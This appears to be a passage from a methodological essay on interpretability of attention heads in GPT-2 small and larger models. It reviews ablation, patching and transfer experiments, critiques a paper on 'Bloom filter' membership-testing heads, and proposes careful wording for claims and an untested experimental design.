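$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, M x_j$$

We can change the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the values $M x_j$ separately. We can also change the head's output only in the input to one later component, or only along one direction.

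| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the attention pattern, change the values | what the head reads at each position | where it attends | Does it matter what the head retrieves? |
| Change the queries | where the head attends | the values | Does it matter where the head looks? |
| Ablate one path | the output as one later component receives it | the output as all the others receive it | Which later component uses the output? |
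| Patch one direction | the output's component along a vector $v$ | everything perpendicular to $v$ | Does the model use this part of the output? |

Balogh conjectures that the QK circuit performs the membership test and that what the heads write is secondary, but doesn't test this. We could test it on "One nurse paged the other nurse" by keeping the head's attention from the second "nurse" fixed and replacing the value at the first "nurse" with the value "doctor" would have there. If the predictions stayed the same, it wouldn't matter which word the head had retrieved.

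We can also freeze the attention patterns of the other heads while ablating one. Removing an early head changes the residual stream, so later heads may attend to different positions. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, a study of how well language models predict human reading times, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) set one head's attention weights to zero while keeping the original attention weights of all the others. This excludes any damage caused by later heads attending elsewhere. If removing L0H1 did much less damage under this condition than in an ordinary ablation, its output would affect later heads mainly by changing where they attend.

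Path ablation is most practical for late heads. In GPT-2 small, L0H1's output goes directly to 132 later heads, 12 MLPs and the final logits, while a head in layer 10 has few components after it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ablated different paths from L10H7 and found that most of its effect on the loss came from the direct path to the logits. They could therefore explain most of what the head does without first working out how later components use its output.

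### Keeping only the hypothesised mechanism

L10H7 is one of the two heads that lower the logit of the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. McDougall and colleagues hypothesised that, on ordinary text, earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, and L10H7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. They call this copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. L10H7's attention therefore also works like a membership test, but for the word the model is about to predict instead of the current word.

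The head's weights support the hypothesis. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits fall most. The researchers also gave the head a query that represents a prediction of one token and compared its attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token scored highest in 95.7% of cases. The match was weaker when the query represented an input token instead of a prediction. This is evidence against the explanation that the head just matches similar vectors, which might have produced the 95.7% result because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and predictions.

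These results show that the head can suppress copies, but it might also do other things, and removing the whole head wouldn't show whether it does. Suppose one head only matches repeats, another also matches brackets, and removing either raises the loss by 0.05. This measurement doesn't distinguish the two heads. If we instead remove everything each head does except repeat matching, the first keeps its whole effect and the second loses part of it. This second experiment tests whether the description of a head is complete.

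McDougall and colleagues did this for L10H7 in two steps:

1. At each position, they kept what the head retrieves only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there. They replaced the rest with averages.
2. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, and compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The share of the effect explained is

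$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{keep}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}}$$

where $\bar D_{\text{keep}}$ is the average divergence when only the mechanism remains, and $\bar D_{\text{mean}}$ is the average divergence under mean ablation.

| What they kept | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only strongly predicted source tokens (step 1) | 95.2% |
| Only the suppression of each source token (step 2) | 81.1% |
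| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions, on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most | 88.1% |

For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so the 76.9% doesn't mean that copy suppression reproduces 77% of the head's output. If we halved the head's deviation from its average, about a quarter of the divergence would remain, and the formula would give 75%. Similarly, the remaining 23.1% corresponds to an error in the logits about 48% as large as the change from removing the head ($\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$). The result is still impressive because the test discarded 95% of the source tokens and all but one direction of what the head retrieves from each remaining token.

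The result also depends on how varied the test text is. The text came from OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of data GPT-2 was trained on. If we tested our imaginary bracket-matching head only on sentences without brackets, repeat matching would appear to explain 100% of its effect. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when copy suppression switches on or how strongly it acts.

The same approach would be harder for L0H1 and L0H5. We can describe L10H7's output by the words whose logits it lowers, but most of an early head's effect probably passes through later layers. We'd have to specify what those layers read before we could remove everything else.

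### Damaging one ability at a time

A double dissociation is a pair of results in which damage to one part impairs task 1 but not task 2, while damage to another part does the reverse. Neuropsychologists use this pattern to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Either result alone could mean that one task is more fragile. For example, if translation is harder than copying, almost any damage might affect translation first. But that difference in difficulty can't explain why different damage affects only copying.

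In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They were inspired by a patient with a brain injury who read "CANARY" as "parrot", evidently reaching the word's meaning without its exact spelling. They suspected that language models might also have separate routes for copying meanings and copying tokens.

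To find the heads, researchers took text containing a repeat and replaced its first half with other tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then restored one head's original output at a single position. Restoring a token-copying head's output raises the probability of the next token, while restoring a concept-copying head's output raises the probability of the token after that, when both belong to one word. For example, if "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", they restore the head's output just before "w" and measure the rise in the probability of "ax" one step later. They reasoned that a head with this effect carries the whole word.

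They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of each type with averages. The test prompts gave a list of ten words and asked the model to continue a second list, which might contain translations or copies. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Concept-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | little effect | accuracy falls |
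| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

The first two rows form a double dissociation. The third resembles the earlier example of two heads feeding an OR, because either route seems to be enough for copying ordinary words. The models' errors also fit this account. After losing 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

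The separation was less clean in other models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token-copying heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on far less text, 0.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept-copying heads also damaged nonsense copying, which suggests that the two sets of heads overlap more. In Llama-3-8b, tasks that change capitalisation seemed to use both routes.

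Every model also had a few heads that ranked among the top 64 for both kinds of copying. Removing one of these heads entirely would damage both routes, so it couldn't give us a double dissociation. We would have to remove two different parts of the head's output separately and see whether each removal affects a different task. L0H1 and L0H5 would need the same test.

Feucht and colleagues also separated roles by copying outputs between prompts. In Llama-2-7b, they copied the outputs of the top 80 concept-copying heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into one for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". When they copied the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the output language changed but the original meaning stayed the same. These results are more specific than the ablations because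 they show which part of the answer each group of heads can change.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether a head that passes the usual tests for a role also passes a transfer test. He studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. The study had four steps:

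1. **Necessity.** Setting a head's output to zero has to hurt one kind of question more than the others. Quirke ranked heads by this difference and kept the top five for each kind.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier has to be able to tell from the heads' outputs what kind of question the model is answering.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** After ablation, restoring the original output has to undo the damage. Quirke restored it separately in the prompt and in the answer, to find out where the model needs it.
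4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another has to make the model perform the first operation.

The transfer test needs controls because a patch can raise the score of the source prompt's answer for several reasons. In one control, the two prompts require the same operation but differ in other ways. In another, they have the same answer but require different operations. If patching has as large an effect in either control as in the real test, the patch is probably transferring something other than the operation.

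Qwen's time questions, such as what time it is some hours after or before another, looked like a promising case.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the top five heads | log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.875 nats; by at most 0.486 for any other kind of question |
| Restoring L0H0 in the second half of the prompt | repaired 82% of the damage from removing it |
| Restoring L0H0 in the answer | repaired 6% |
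| Moving L0H0's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 |
| Control with the same operation in both prompts | log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 |

The control had a larger effect than the rise of 1.209, even though there was no operation to change, and the patch also raised the scores of other answers, including impossible ones. The rise is therefore not good evidence that L0H0 carries "add" specifically. Quirke concludes that the head carries broad information about the prompt. This is unsurprising for a head in layer 0, which can write only a blend of the prompt's words and numbers. Moving that blend to another prompt moves the numbers as well as any word that indicates the operation.

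Quirke lists heads and groups of heads that passed the prompt-repair test, but none of them passed the transfer test. Some patches had almost no effect. Restoring L0H5 in Llama, for example, repaired all the damage to questions about numbers, but moving its output changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

A head that writes nearly the same output on every prompt could produce this last pattern, because moving its output to another prompt would change almost nothing. A classifier might still identify the question from variation in the output that later layers don't use. Repeating the first step with mean ablation would show whether L0H5 is such a head.

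Quirke acknowledges limits to the negative results. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type, and most of the transfer results have no confidence intervals. The test also looked only at heads, so MLPs or untested combinations of components could represent an operation.

The test might also miss an operation that a head does carry. When Quirke injected a known function vector into Qwen, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0% if the prompt left the task open, but the vector never worked if the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small model that he trained to add and subtract, he overrode the prompt's operation, raising the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two didn't form a compact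 representation of the operation, and it involved the residual stream rather than a head. Quirke therefore doesn't treat the failed transfers as proof that no head in the larger models carries an operation.

### Filter heads

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, moved a computation between prompts by copying attention heads' queries, even when the second prompt explicitly asked for something else. They gave Llama-70B a list of items and asked it to pick out, for example, the fruit. Certain heads attended from the end of the prompt to the item that met the criterion. When the researchers copied these heads' queries into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle, the heads attended to the fruit in the new list.

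With 79 heads patched at once, the model ranked the fruit above all other items in 86.3% of cases. The same heads worked nearly as well when the criterion was a person's profession (83.6%) and less well for nationality (50.4%). For rhyming words, the success rate was only 4.1%, so the heads seem to filter by meaning rather than sound.

Another intervention separated the two sides of the QK circuit. After moving the query for "fruit", the researchers swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. Evidently, the query carries the criterion and the keys carry the items' properties.

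The heads were also necessary for some tasks. When the researchers prevented them from retrieving anything except the first token, accuracy at picking the right item fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to random heads. But checking whether the list contains any item of a given kind, the task most like a membership test, hardly depended on the heads found for it, and accuracy stayed at 98.6%.

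Several differences could explain the contrast with Quirke's results. Sen Sharma and colleagues selected heads for their ability to transfer a criterion, while Quirke selected heads whose removal harmed performance. Sen Sharma and colleagues also patched queries instead of outputs, used a much larger model and changed many heads together. They found that patching a single head was often too weak to change the answer, perhaps because the other filter heads kept attending to the original item. Quirke's tests of one to five heads could have failed for the same reason.

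Experiments on filter heads also show that a transfer can fail because the model uses a different method. When the question came before the list, transferring the heads' queries had almost no effect. Further experiments suggested that, with this order, the model marks matching items as it processes the list, so at the end of the prompt it only has to find the mark. When the researchers moved the mark to another item, the model selected that item.

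### When patching one direction misleads

Patching one direction of an activation is the most precise of these interventions, but it can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network that outputs its input to show what can go wrong. The network maps an input $x$ to three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The first hidden value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always 0, and only the third passes $x$ to the output.

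Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching $h_3$, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ affects the output by itself. The patch takes the difference in $h_1$ between the inputs and writes part of it into $h_2$, which is otherwise never active. Someone who searched for a direction that changes the output could easily find this one and conclude that the network stores $x$ there.

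Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the Mary-and-John task, later heads use information about which name came first. Earlier work had found the MLP in layer 8 unimportant for this task. Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP for a direction that makes the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

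| What they patched in the layer 8 MLP | Reduction in the preference |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| Only the part of this direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Two results suggest that the model may not use the direction found in the MLP. Patching that direction alone had a large effect, while patching the whole activation didn't. Most of the effect also disappeared when the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output was removed, which should have made little difference if the direction really carried the information. Patching a single direction is especially likely to mislead in MLPs because GPT-2's MLPs compress 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. In the residual stream, the same kind of search found a direction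 that reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and further tests supported the conclusion that the model does use that direction.

One could argue that the "illusory" direction in the toy network is as real as $h_3$. On input $x$, the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ is $x/\sqrt2$ and the output weight along this direction is $\sqrt2$, so it contributes $x$ to the output. The direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes $-x$, which cancels the $x$ from $h_3$. In these rotated coordinates, the illusory direction therefore accounts for the whole output.

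Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network and say they use its three labels only for exposition. They answer that a real transformer gives us less freedom to choose coordinates, because the rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components holds a pair of signals that exactly cancel. Their argument seems right for the MLP in layer 8, where we have independent evidence about which components the model uses for the task. Without such evidence, we can't conclude from a successful patch alone that the model normally uses the direction.

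### An experiment for L0H1 and L0H5

These methods could be combined to find out what the rest of GPT-2 small uses from L0H1 and L0H5. The following design is a proposal, and its predictions are untested.

**Passages.** We would start with a few thousand passages of web text, from ten to several hundred tokens long, each containing a content word that occurs exactly twice. For each passage, we'd make a version in which the first occurrence is a different word of similar frequency. Balogh's matched sentences change the later word, so they compare predictions after different words. Changing the earlier word avoids this:

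- One nurse paged the other nurse
- One doctor paged the other nurse

The last word is "nurse" in both versions, but only the first contains an earlier "nurse". A third version would change an unrelated word, such as "paged", to show how much any change of context affects the predictions.

We would record the loss on each of the next few tokens, separately for repeated and new words, rather than averaging over whole sentences. We would also record the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

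**The membership direction.** Let $h_R$ and $h_N$ be a head's output at the last "nurse" when the word is repeated and when it is new. Using half of the passages, we'd calculate

$$d = \mathbb{E}[h_R - h_N], \qquad v = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

and use the other half for the tests. In layer 0, the difference may consist mainly of positional information, which depends on how far apart the copies are, so we'd need a separate $v$ for each range of distances.

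Calculating $v$ from the outputs, instead of searching for the direction with the largest effect, also guards against the illusion. The activation along a dormant direction is about the same in both versions, so $d$ has almost no component along it. In the toy network, $d$ would point along $(1, 0, 1)$, which has no $h_2$ component.

**Interventions.** At the word of interest, we would make four changes, one at a time:

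1. *Whole swap:* replace the head's output with its output in the other version of the passage.
2. *Membership swap:* replace only the component along $v$.
3. *Remainder swap:* keep the component along $v$ and take everything else from a different passage, at the same position and with the same repeat status.
4. *Copy replacement:* keep the component along $v$ and replace everything else with what the head would write if it attended only to the current token.

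The whole swap shows how much effect the repeat can have through this head. If the membership swap has a much smaller effect, the information about repeats doesn't lie along one direction. This could happen if the head writes almost nothing at new words and a copy of the word at repeats, because the difference between the two outputs would then point in a different direction for each word. In that case, we'd use the whole swap to test membership. For the remainder swap, we'd add $h_R - h_N$ to the head's output at a new word from another passage.

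| If the head | Membership swap | Remainder swap | Copy replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| only reports repeats | damage after repeated and new words | no damage | no damage |
| copies the current token, and later layers ignore the change at repeats | no damage | damage after repeated and new words | no damage |
| copies the current token, and later layers also use the change at repeats | damage after repeated and new words | damage after repeated and new words | no damage |
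| reports repeats and performs an unrelated computation | damage after repeated and new words | damage wherever the second computation matters | damage wherever the second computation matters |
| writes nothing the model needs, so that the harm under mean ablation came from the averages | no damage | no damage | no damage |

If the heads have further roles, as Balogh suggests, the results should match the fourth row. The clearest evidence for such roles would be a double dissociation within a single head, in which the membership swap harms predictions that depend on a repeat and the copy replacement harms a different, identifiable set of predictions. The last column separates a second computation from simple copying, which Balogh's ablations couldn't do.

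As a control, we would repeat the membership swap for each head along 1,000 random directions, scaled so that the output changes by the same amount. The ten other heads in layer 0 would provide a second, weaker comparison.

We'd also have to swap the outputs of L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0 together, since these heads may compensate for one another. We could then repeat any swap that hurts performance, either along one path at a time or with the attention patterns of later heads frozen, to find out which components use the signal.

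**Sample size.** Balogh's mean ablation of L0H1 raised the loss by about 0.037 nats per token with a repeat and 0.054 without one. If the effect on a single prediction had a standard deviation of 0.2 nats across passages, 2,000 test passages would give a standard error of about 0.0045 nats, small enough to detect an effect a third the size of Balogh's smaller one. GPT-2 small takes little compute to run, so the number of suitable passages would probably be the main limit on sample size.

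Applying the membership swap at new words follows Mueller's advice to switch on a component where it is normally inactive. If this changed the predictions but removing the signal at a true repeat did not, the head's signal would be sufficient but not necessary for later layers to process a word as repeated.

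## How a paper should state what it has found

Until someone runs an experiment of this kind, a paper about L0H1 and L0H5 can report only where the heads attend and what happens when we replace everything they write. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to word such results. A paper should state three things:

1. the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly
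2. the class of interventions that we would need to estimate it
3. the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart

Balogh's mean ablation replaces the whole output of each of the four candidate heads with that head's average output. The estimand is the average change in perplexity this causes on sentences of a stated kind. The equivalence class contains every explanation that predicts harm both with and without a repeated content word, including that the heads perform a second computation and that they only report repeats.

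Joshi and colleagues illustrate equivalence classes with two iron filings, only one of them magnetic. The filings look and weigh the same, so we need a magnet to tell them apart. Two heads in layer 0 can likewise attend equally to earlier copies, even though one clearly marks repeats in its output and the other hardly does, so we can't tell them apart from attention data, however much we collect.

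The claim also has to match the type of evidence. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three types:

| Type | Question about a head |
|---|---|
| Association | Does the head attend more to an earlier position when that position holds the current token? |
| Intervention | Do the model's predictions change, on average, when we replace the head's output? |
| Counterfactual | In this sentence, would the prediction after the second "nurse" have been different if the head had written something else? |

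Evidence of one type does not support claims of a later type. To see how often papers break this rule, Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. Under their codebook, saying that a head "performs" a task based on attention patterns overstates the evidence by two levels, and calling a head "necessary" based on an ablation overstates it by one.

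The 53.5% figure is rough. When seven models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself came to 42%. The materials are also inconsistent about the verb "encodes", which the codebook lists with the strongest claims and the checklist for authors lists under association. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to treat the result as a sign that the field's findings are unreliable. The result does suggest that verbs are a poor way to convey the strength of evidence, since even careful readers disagree about what they imply.

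Their treatment of necessity is less convincing. They class necessity as a counterfactual claim, which they consider hard to verify because we have to specify what stays fixed. This is an obstacle in medicine, where nobody can relive the same week without the drug they took. But a language model's weights and input determine its logits, so we can run the same sentence again with the head ablated and compare the logits. This answers the counterfactual question for one sentence and one replacement of the head's output, and a head's necessity for a task is an average of such answers.

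The same problem arises when the claim is about something other than the head's output. To find out whether the model would have predicted a different word "if it had not recognised the repeat", we'd have to know which change to its activations amounts to not recognising a repeat.

### Why the kinds of evidence do not form a strict ladder

Huang uses a finer ordering of claims about attention heads: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. She places her five heads in GPT-2 small at the third level, intervention effect, because the evidence that they matter more for copying than for addition was weak. She therefore does not claim that they "compute induction", and says that claim would need further evidence, such as activation patching or interventions on particular directions.

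Her claim matches her evidence well, but the ordering suggests that a head at one level has also passed the levels below it, which isn't always true. A head that writes the same vector on every input can show a large intervention effect under zero ablation without decodability, because no classifier could read anything about the input from its output.

Quirke also describes his tests as a ladder, while warning that passing one does not guarantee passing the next. The heads that failed only the transfer test fit this description, but others do not. In Qwen, L23H12 was necessary for arithmetic and its output was decodable, but restoring that output in the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage from removing it. The model needed the head mainly while producing the answer. Failing the prompt-repair test therefore reflects where in the text this head matters and does not weaken the evidence for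 its importance.

It is therefore more informative to list the tests that a head passed and failed than to assign it a level.

### What each result supports

The table below suggests wording for six kinds of result. The letters stand for measured values, which should come with confidence intervals.

| Evidence obtained | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support | Experiment that would close the gap |
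|---|---|---|---|
| Attention selectivity | "On these inputs, the head attends x times as much to an earlier copy of the current token as to a random position after a new token." | "The head tells the model whether a token has occurred before." | Swap the head's output between matched passages with and without the repeat, and measure the predictions. |
| Ablation harm | "Replacing the head's output with its average raised the loss by x on these sentences." | "The model needs the head's repeat detection." | Change only the part of the output that differs at repeats. |
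| Null ablation | "Removing this head alone changed the loss by less than x on these sentences." | "The model does not use this head." | Remove it together with possible substitutes, and activate it where it is normally inactive. |
| Specificity | "Removing the head harmed copying by x more than it harmed addition." | "This is a copying head." | Compare more tasks that the model can do, then remove everything the head does except copying. |
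| Same-prompt repair | "Restoring the head's output in the prompt undid x% of the damage from removing it." | "The head carries the operation that the prompt asks for." | Move the output to a prompt that asks for another operation, with controls that keep the operation or the answer the same. |
| Transfer | "Moving this activation made the model perform the first prompt's operation in x% of cases, compared with y% in controls." | "The model normally uses this activation to choose the operation." | Remove the activation's normal variation on unaltered prompts and test whether the model still chooses correctly. |

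A sentence in the third column may well be true. For example, Sen Sharma and colleagues write that filter heads encode a criterion in their queries. An ablation result alone would not justify the word "encode", but their transfer experiments support it.

Papers should state negative results with the same care. Quirke found a direction in Qwen that separates addition from subtraction inside expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. In 32 trials, adding this direction while the model was generating its answer never produced the other operation's result. The 95% interval for the success rate extends to 10.9%, so Quirke concludes only that this direction has no large effect at the layer he tested. A similar attempt on Llama failed for technical reasons before he could add the direction, so he does not count it as evidence either way.

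### Balogh's wording

Balogh is open about the limits of the evidence. He describes the results as behavioural in a note at the start of that section, calls the role of the QK circuit an untested conjecture in the background section, and reports in the limitations section that the two ablation methods disagree. He also withdrew L3H0, which had looked like the best candidate. But several prominent phrases in the paper are stronger than these caveats allow.

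The abstract calls the heads membership testers "dedicating themselves" to the question of whether a token has appeared before. The phrase suggests that they do nothing else, yet the abstract ends by giving them broader roles. The phrase also attributes a purpose to them, which attention weights cannot show.

Balogh then calls the heads a "novel functional category". "Functional" is fair if it means a regular behaviour, but many readers will take it to mean a contribution to later computation, and Balogh doesn't show what the heads contribute. "Novel" is harder to defend. None of the three heads is among the induction or previous-token heads that Balogh identified, but all three rank in the top four for duplicate-token behaviour, and Balogh accepts in the discussion section that researchers already knew them as duplicate-token heads. The new work is the tests with other kinds of word, with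 up to 180 unique tokens and with words of graded similarity.

The phrase "dominant but not exclusive function" comes from the ablation section. An ablation can show that one role is dominant only if it measures the roles separately, and this one removed them all together. Mean ablation, which Balogh prefers, even did slightly more harm on sentences without a repeated content word. In the limitations section, Balogh more carefully describes membership testing as the dominant *behavioural* signature. That could be right, but establishing it would require measuring what share of the heads' attention on ordinary text goes to earlier copies.

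The conclusion also states as fact that the QK projections are the heads' "hash functions", but later leaves open whether the QK circuit implements a Bloom filter. To claim an implementation, an author has to say which parts of the model correspond to the parts of a Bloom filter. *neural networks learn bloom filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for a network that must give every token in a chosen set the same top score. Tokens in the set always reach that score, so there are no false negatives. A token outside the set that also reaches it is a false positive, and the standard analysis shows how wide the residual stream must be to keep such errors rare. Balogh fits a curve for L1H11 but gives no comparable account of what stores the bits or why a true repeat must always match.

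### A rewritten abstract

The next table gives the main claims of Balogh's abstract, reworded as they could appear in the paper itself. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, forms a new abstract that is shorter than the original.

| Claim in the abstract | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Some heads function as membership testers. | "Three heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 small (L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11) attend selectively to earlier copies of the current token." |
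| The heads generalise to any repeated token. | "They rank among the top four duplicate-token heads and also respond to repeated words other than names." |
| Such heads exist in four models. | "The same attention criteria pick out heads in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and Pythia-160M, for which we do not report the fixed-length control." |
| L0H1 and L0H5 exceed the capacity of a 64-bit Bloom filter. | "With up to 180 unique tokens in the prefix, L0H1 and L0H5 give false positives for at most 4% of new tokens." |
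| L1H11 follows the Bloom filter formula with $R^2 = 1.0$. | "L1H11's rate rises from 63% with 5 unique tokens to 100% with 50. A Bloom filter could produce this curve, but so could an ordinary softmax." |
| L3H0 is a general prefix-attention head. | "A fourth head, L3H0, also attends selectively to repeats, but behaves like ordinary heads in the fixed-length control." |
| The three heads form a multi-resolution system. | "The heads differ in how similar another word must be to attract their attention." |
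| Ablation shows that membership testing coexists with broader roles. | "Replacing the outputs of all four heads with averages raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences that repeat a content word and by 13.0% on sentences that do not. With zeros, the changes were +14.3% and −0.3%. We do not know which part of the outputs is responsible." |

Calling the heads a "system" is not justified because the word implies that they work together. Balogh showed that the heads respond to different ranges of similarity, but not that any later component combines their outputs.

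The subtitle, "Bloom Filters in Transformer Attention Heads", names the least certain claim in the paper. A safer one would be:

> Early attention heads in GPT-2 small attend selectively to repeated tokens

In the results section, the sentence about an ablation should contain the replacement, the inputs and the interval:

> When we replaced the four heads' outputs with their averages over 50 calibration sentences, perplexity on the 100 sentences without a repeated content word rose by 13.0% (95% interval 10.2 to 16.1).

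The limitations section should then name the specific conclusions that a reader might wrongly draw:

> We replaced the heads' whole outputs with averages, so we do not know whether the model uses their response to repeats. The harm on sentences without a repeated content word may come from those averages. We did not measure what the heads write or which later components read it.

This is more useful than a general warning that the evidence is behavioural, because it tells the next researcher what to measure.

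### How to use "consistent with superposition"

Balogh writes that the ablation result is consistent with the superposition hypothesis, but an ablation can't distinguish superposition from a polysemantic head.

The word "consistent" creates a second problem. It means only that the hypothesis doesn't rule out the result. How far the result supports a hypothesis $H$ over a rival $R$ depends on how likely each of them made it:

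$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}$$

Let $H$ be that the heads also perform a second computation and $R$ that they only report repeats, and suppose that we consider the two equally likely at first. If $H$ gives a 90% chance of harm on both kinds of sentence under mean ablation and $R$ gives an 80% chance, observing that harm raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to only 53%. (These values are invented for illustration.)

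Zero ablation did no measurable harm on sentences without a repeated content word. Suppose this result had a 20% chance under $H$, because removing a second computation should usually hurt, and a 50% chance under $R$, because the output of a head that only signals repeats may or may not be close to zero when there is no repeat. If the two results are independent given each hypothesis, the probability of $H$ falls to 31%. Other values would give a different answer, but a paper that reports only the result that fits its hypothesis can easily leave readers too confident.

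"Consistent with" is therefore acceptable if the same passage names the rivals that predict the result about as well, along with any result that fits the favoured hypothesis badly:

> Mean ablation of the heads harmed performance with and without a repeated content word. We would expect this if the heads also performed a second computation, but also if later layers used the heads' signal that a word is new, if the heads copied the current token, or if the averages that replaced the heads' outputs gave later layers false information. Zero ablation did no measurable harm without a repeated content word, which counts against a second computation.

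### Whether careful claims are too vague to be useful

A narrow claim can be very precise, even though researchers might complain that a literature of such claims would be dull and too weak to build on. "These heads may play a role in membership testing" is vague, because hardly any result would count against it. "With 180 unique tokens in the prefix, L0H5 gives a false positive for 0.7% of new tokens" is much narrower, but anyone with a laptop can test it and could show that it is wrong. Adding "may" to a broad claim weakens it without identifying the missing evidence. Joshi and colleagues accordingly rate "may encode" at the same level as "encodes" in their codebook.

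Careful wording doesn't rule out strong claims. McDougall and colleagues could describe L10H7 as a copy-suppression head because they removed everything else it does and measured how much of its effect remained. Strong wording can also turn out to be right. Joshi and colleagues mention a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Their scheme doesn't allow such strong language for the methods that paper used, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

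Researchers need short labels for heads, because repeating three thresholds at every mention would be tedious. The label should describe the behaviour, and the paper should use it only in the sense it defines. Balogh defined a "strong Bloom filter head" by three thresholds, and L3H0 met all of them. When L3H0 failed the fixed-length test, Balogh withdrew the label even though L3H0 still met the definition, so the label must have implied more than the definition stated. If Balogh had called the heads "repeat-attending heads", L3H0 could have kept the name, and the paper could have reported the failed test as a further finding about it.

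### Using the heads to detect hallucinations

A behavioural label can also be useful without a causal claim, just as heart sounds are useful to a doctor. Joshi and colleagues accept this use, and cite a study of classifiers for monitoring Google's Gemini models as an example of good wording, because it reports how well the classifiers work and makes no claim about mechanisms. Such a paper needs evidence that the signal predicts what it is supposed to predict, but not an ablation.

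Balogh proposes treating the heads' false positives as a warning of hallucinations, which are statements a model makes without any basis in its source or in fact. The model computes its attention weights anyway, so monitoring them would take almost no extra computation. But Balogh hasn't tested the idea, and the paper's other results give reasons to doubt it.

All of Balogh's false positives occurred in text that Balogh supplied, so none of them accompanied a hallucination. L1H11 gave false positives for nearly all new tokens once the prefix had 20 unique tokens, so an alarm based on it at the same threshold would sound almost constantly. The false-positive rate peaked at 4.0% for L0H1 and 0.7% for L0H5. If those rates held for ordinary text, an entirely accurate answer with 250 new tokens could set off about ten alarms from L0H1 and two from L0H5.

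Many hallucinations would also fail to set off an alarm. If the source says "Ann paged Lee" and the summary says "Lee paged Ann", every token in the summary has occurred before, so the head cannot respond to a new token as if it were a repeat. Conversely, a correct summary that says "sections" where the source says "chapter" might set off an alarm because the two words have similar vectors.

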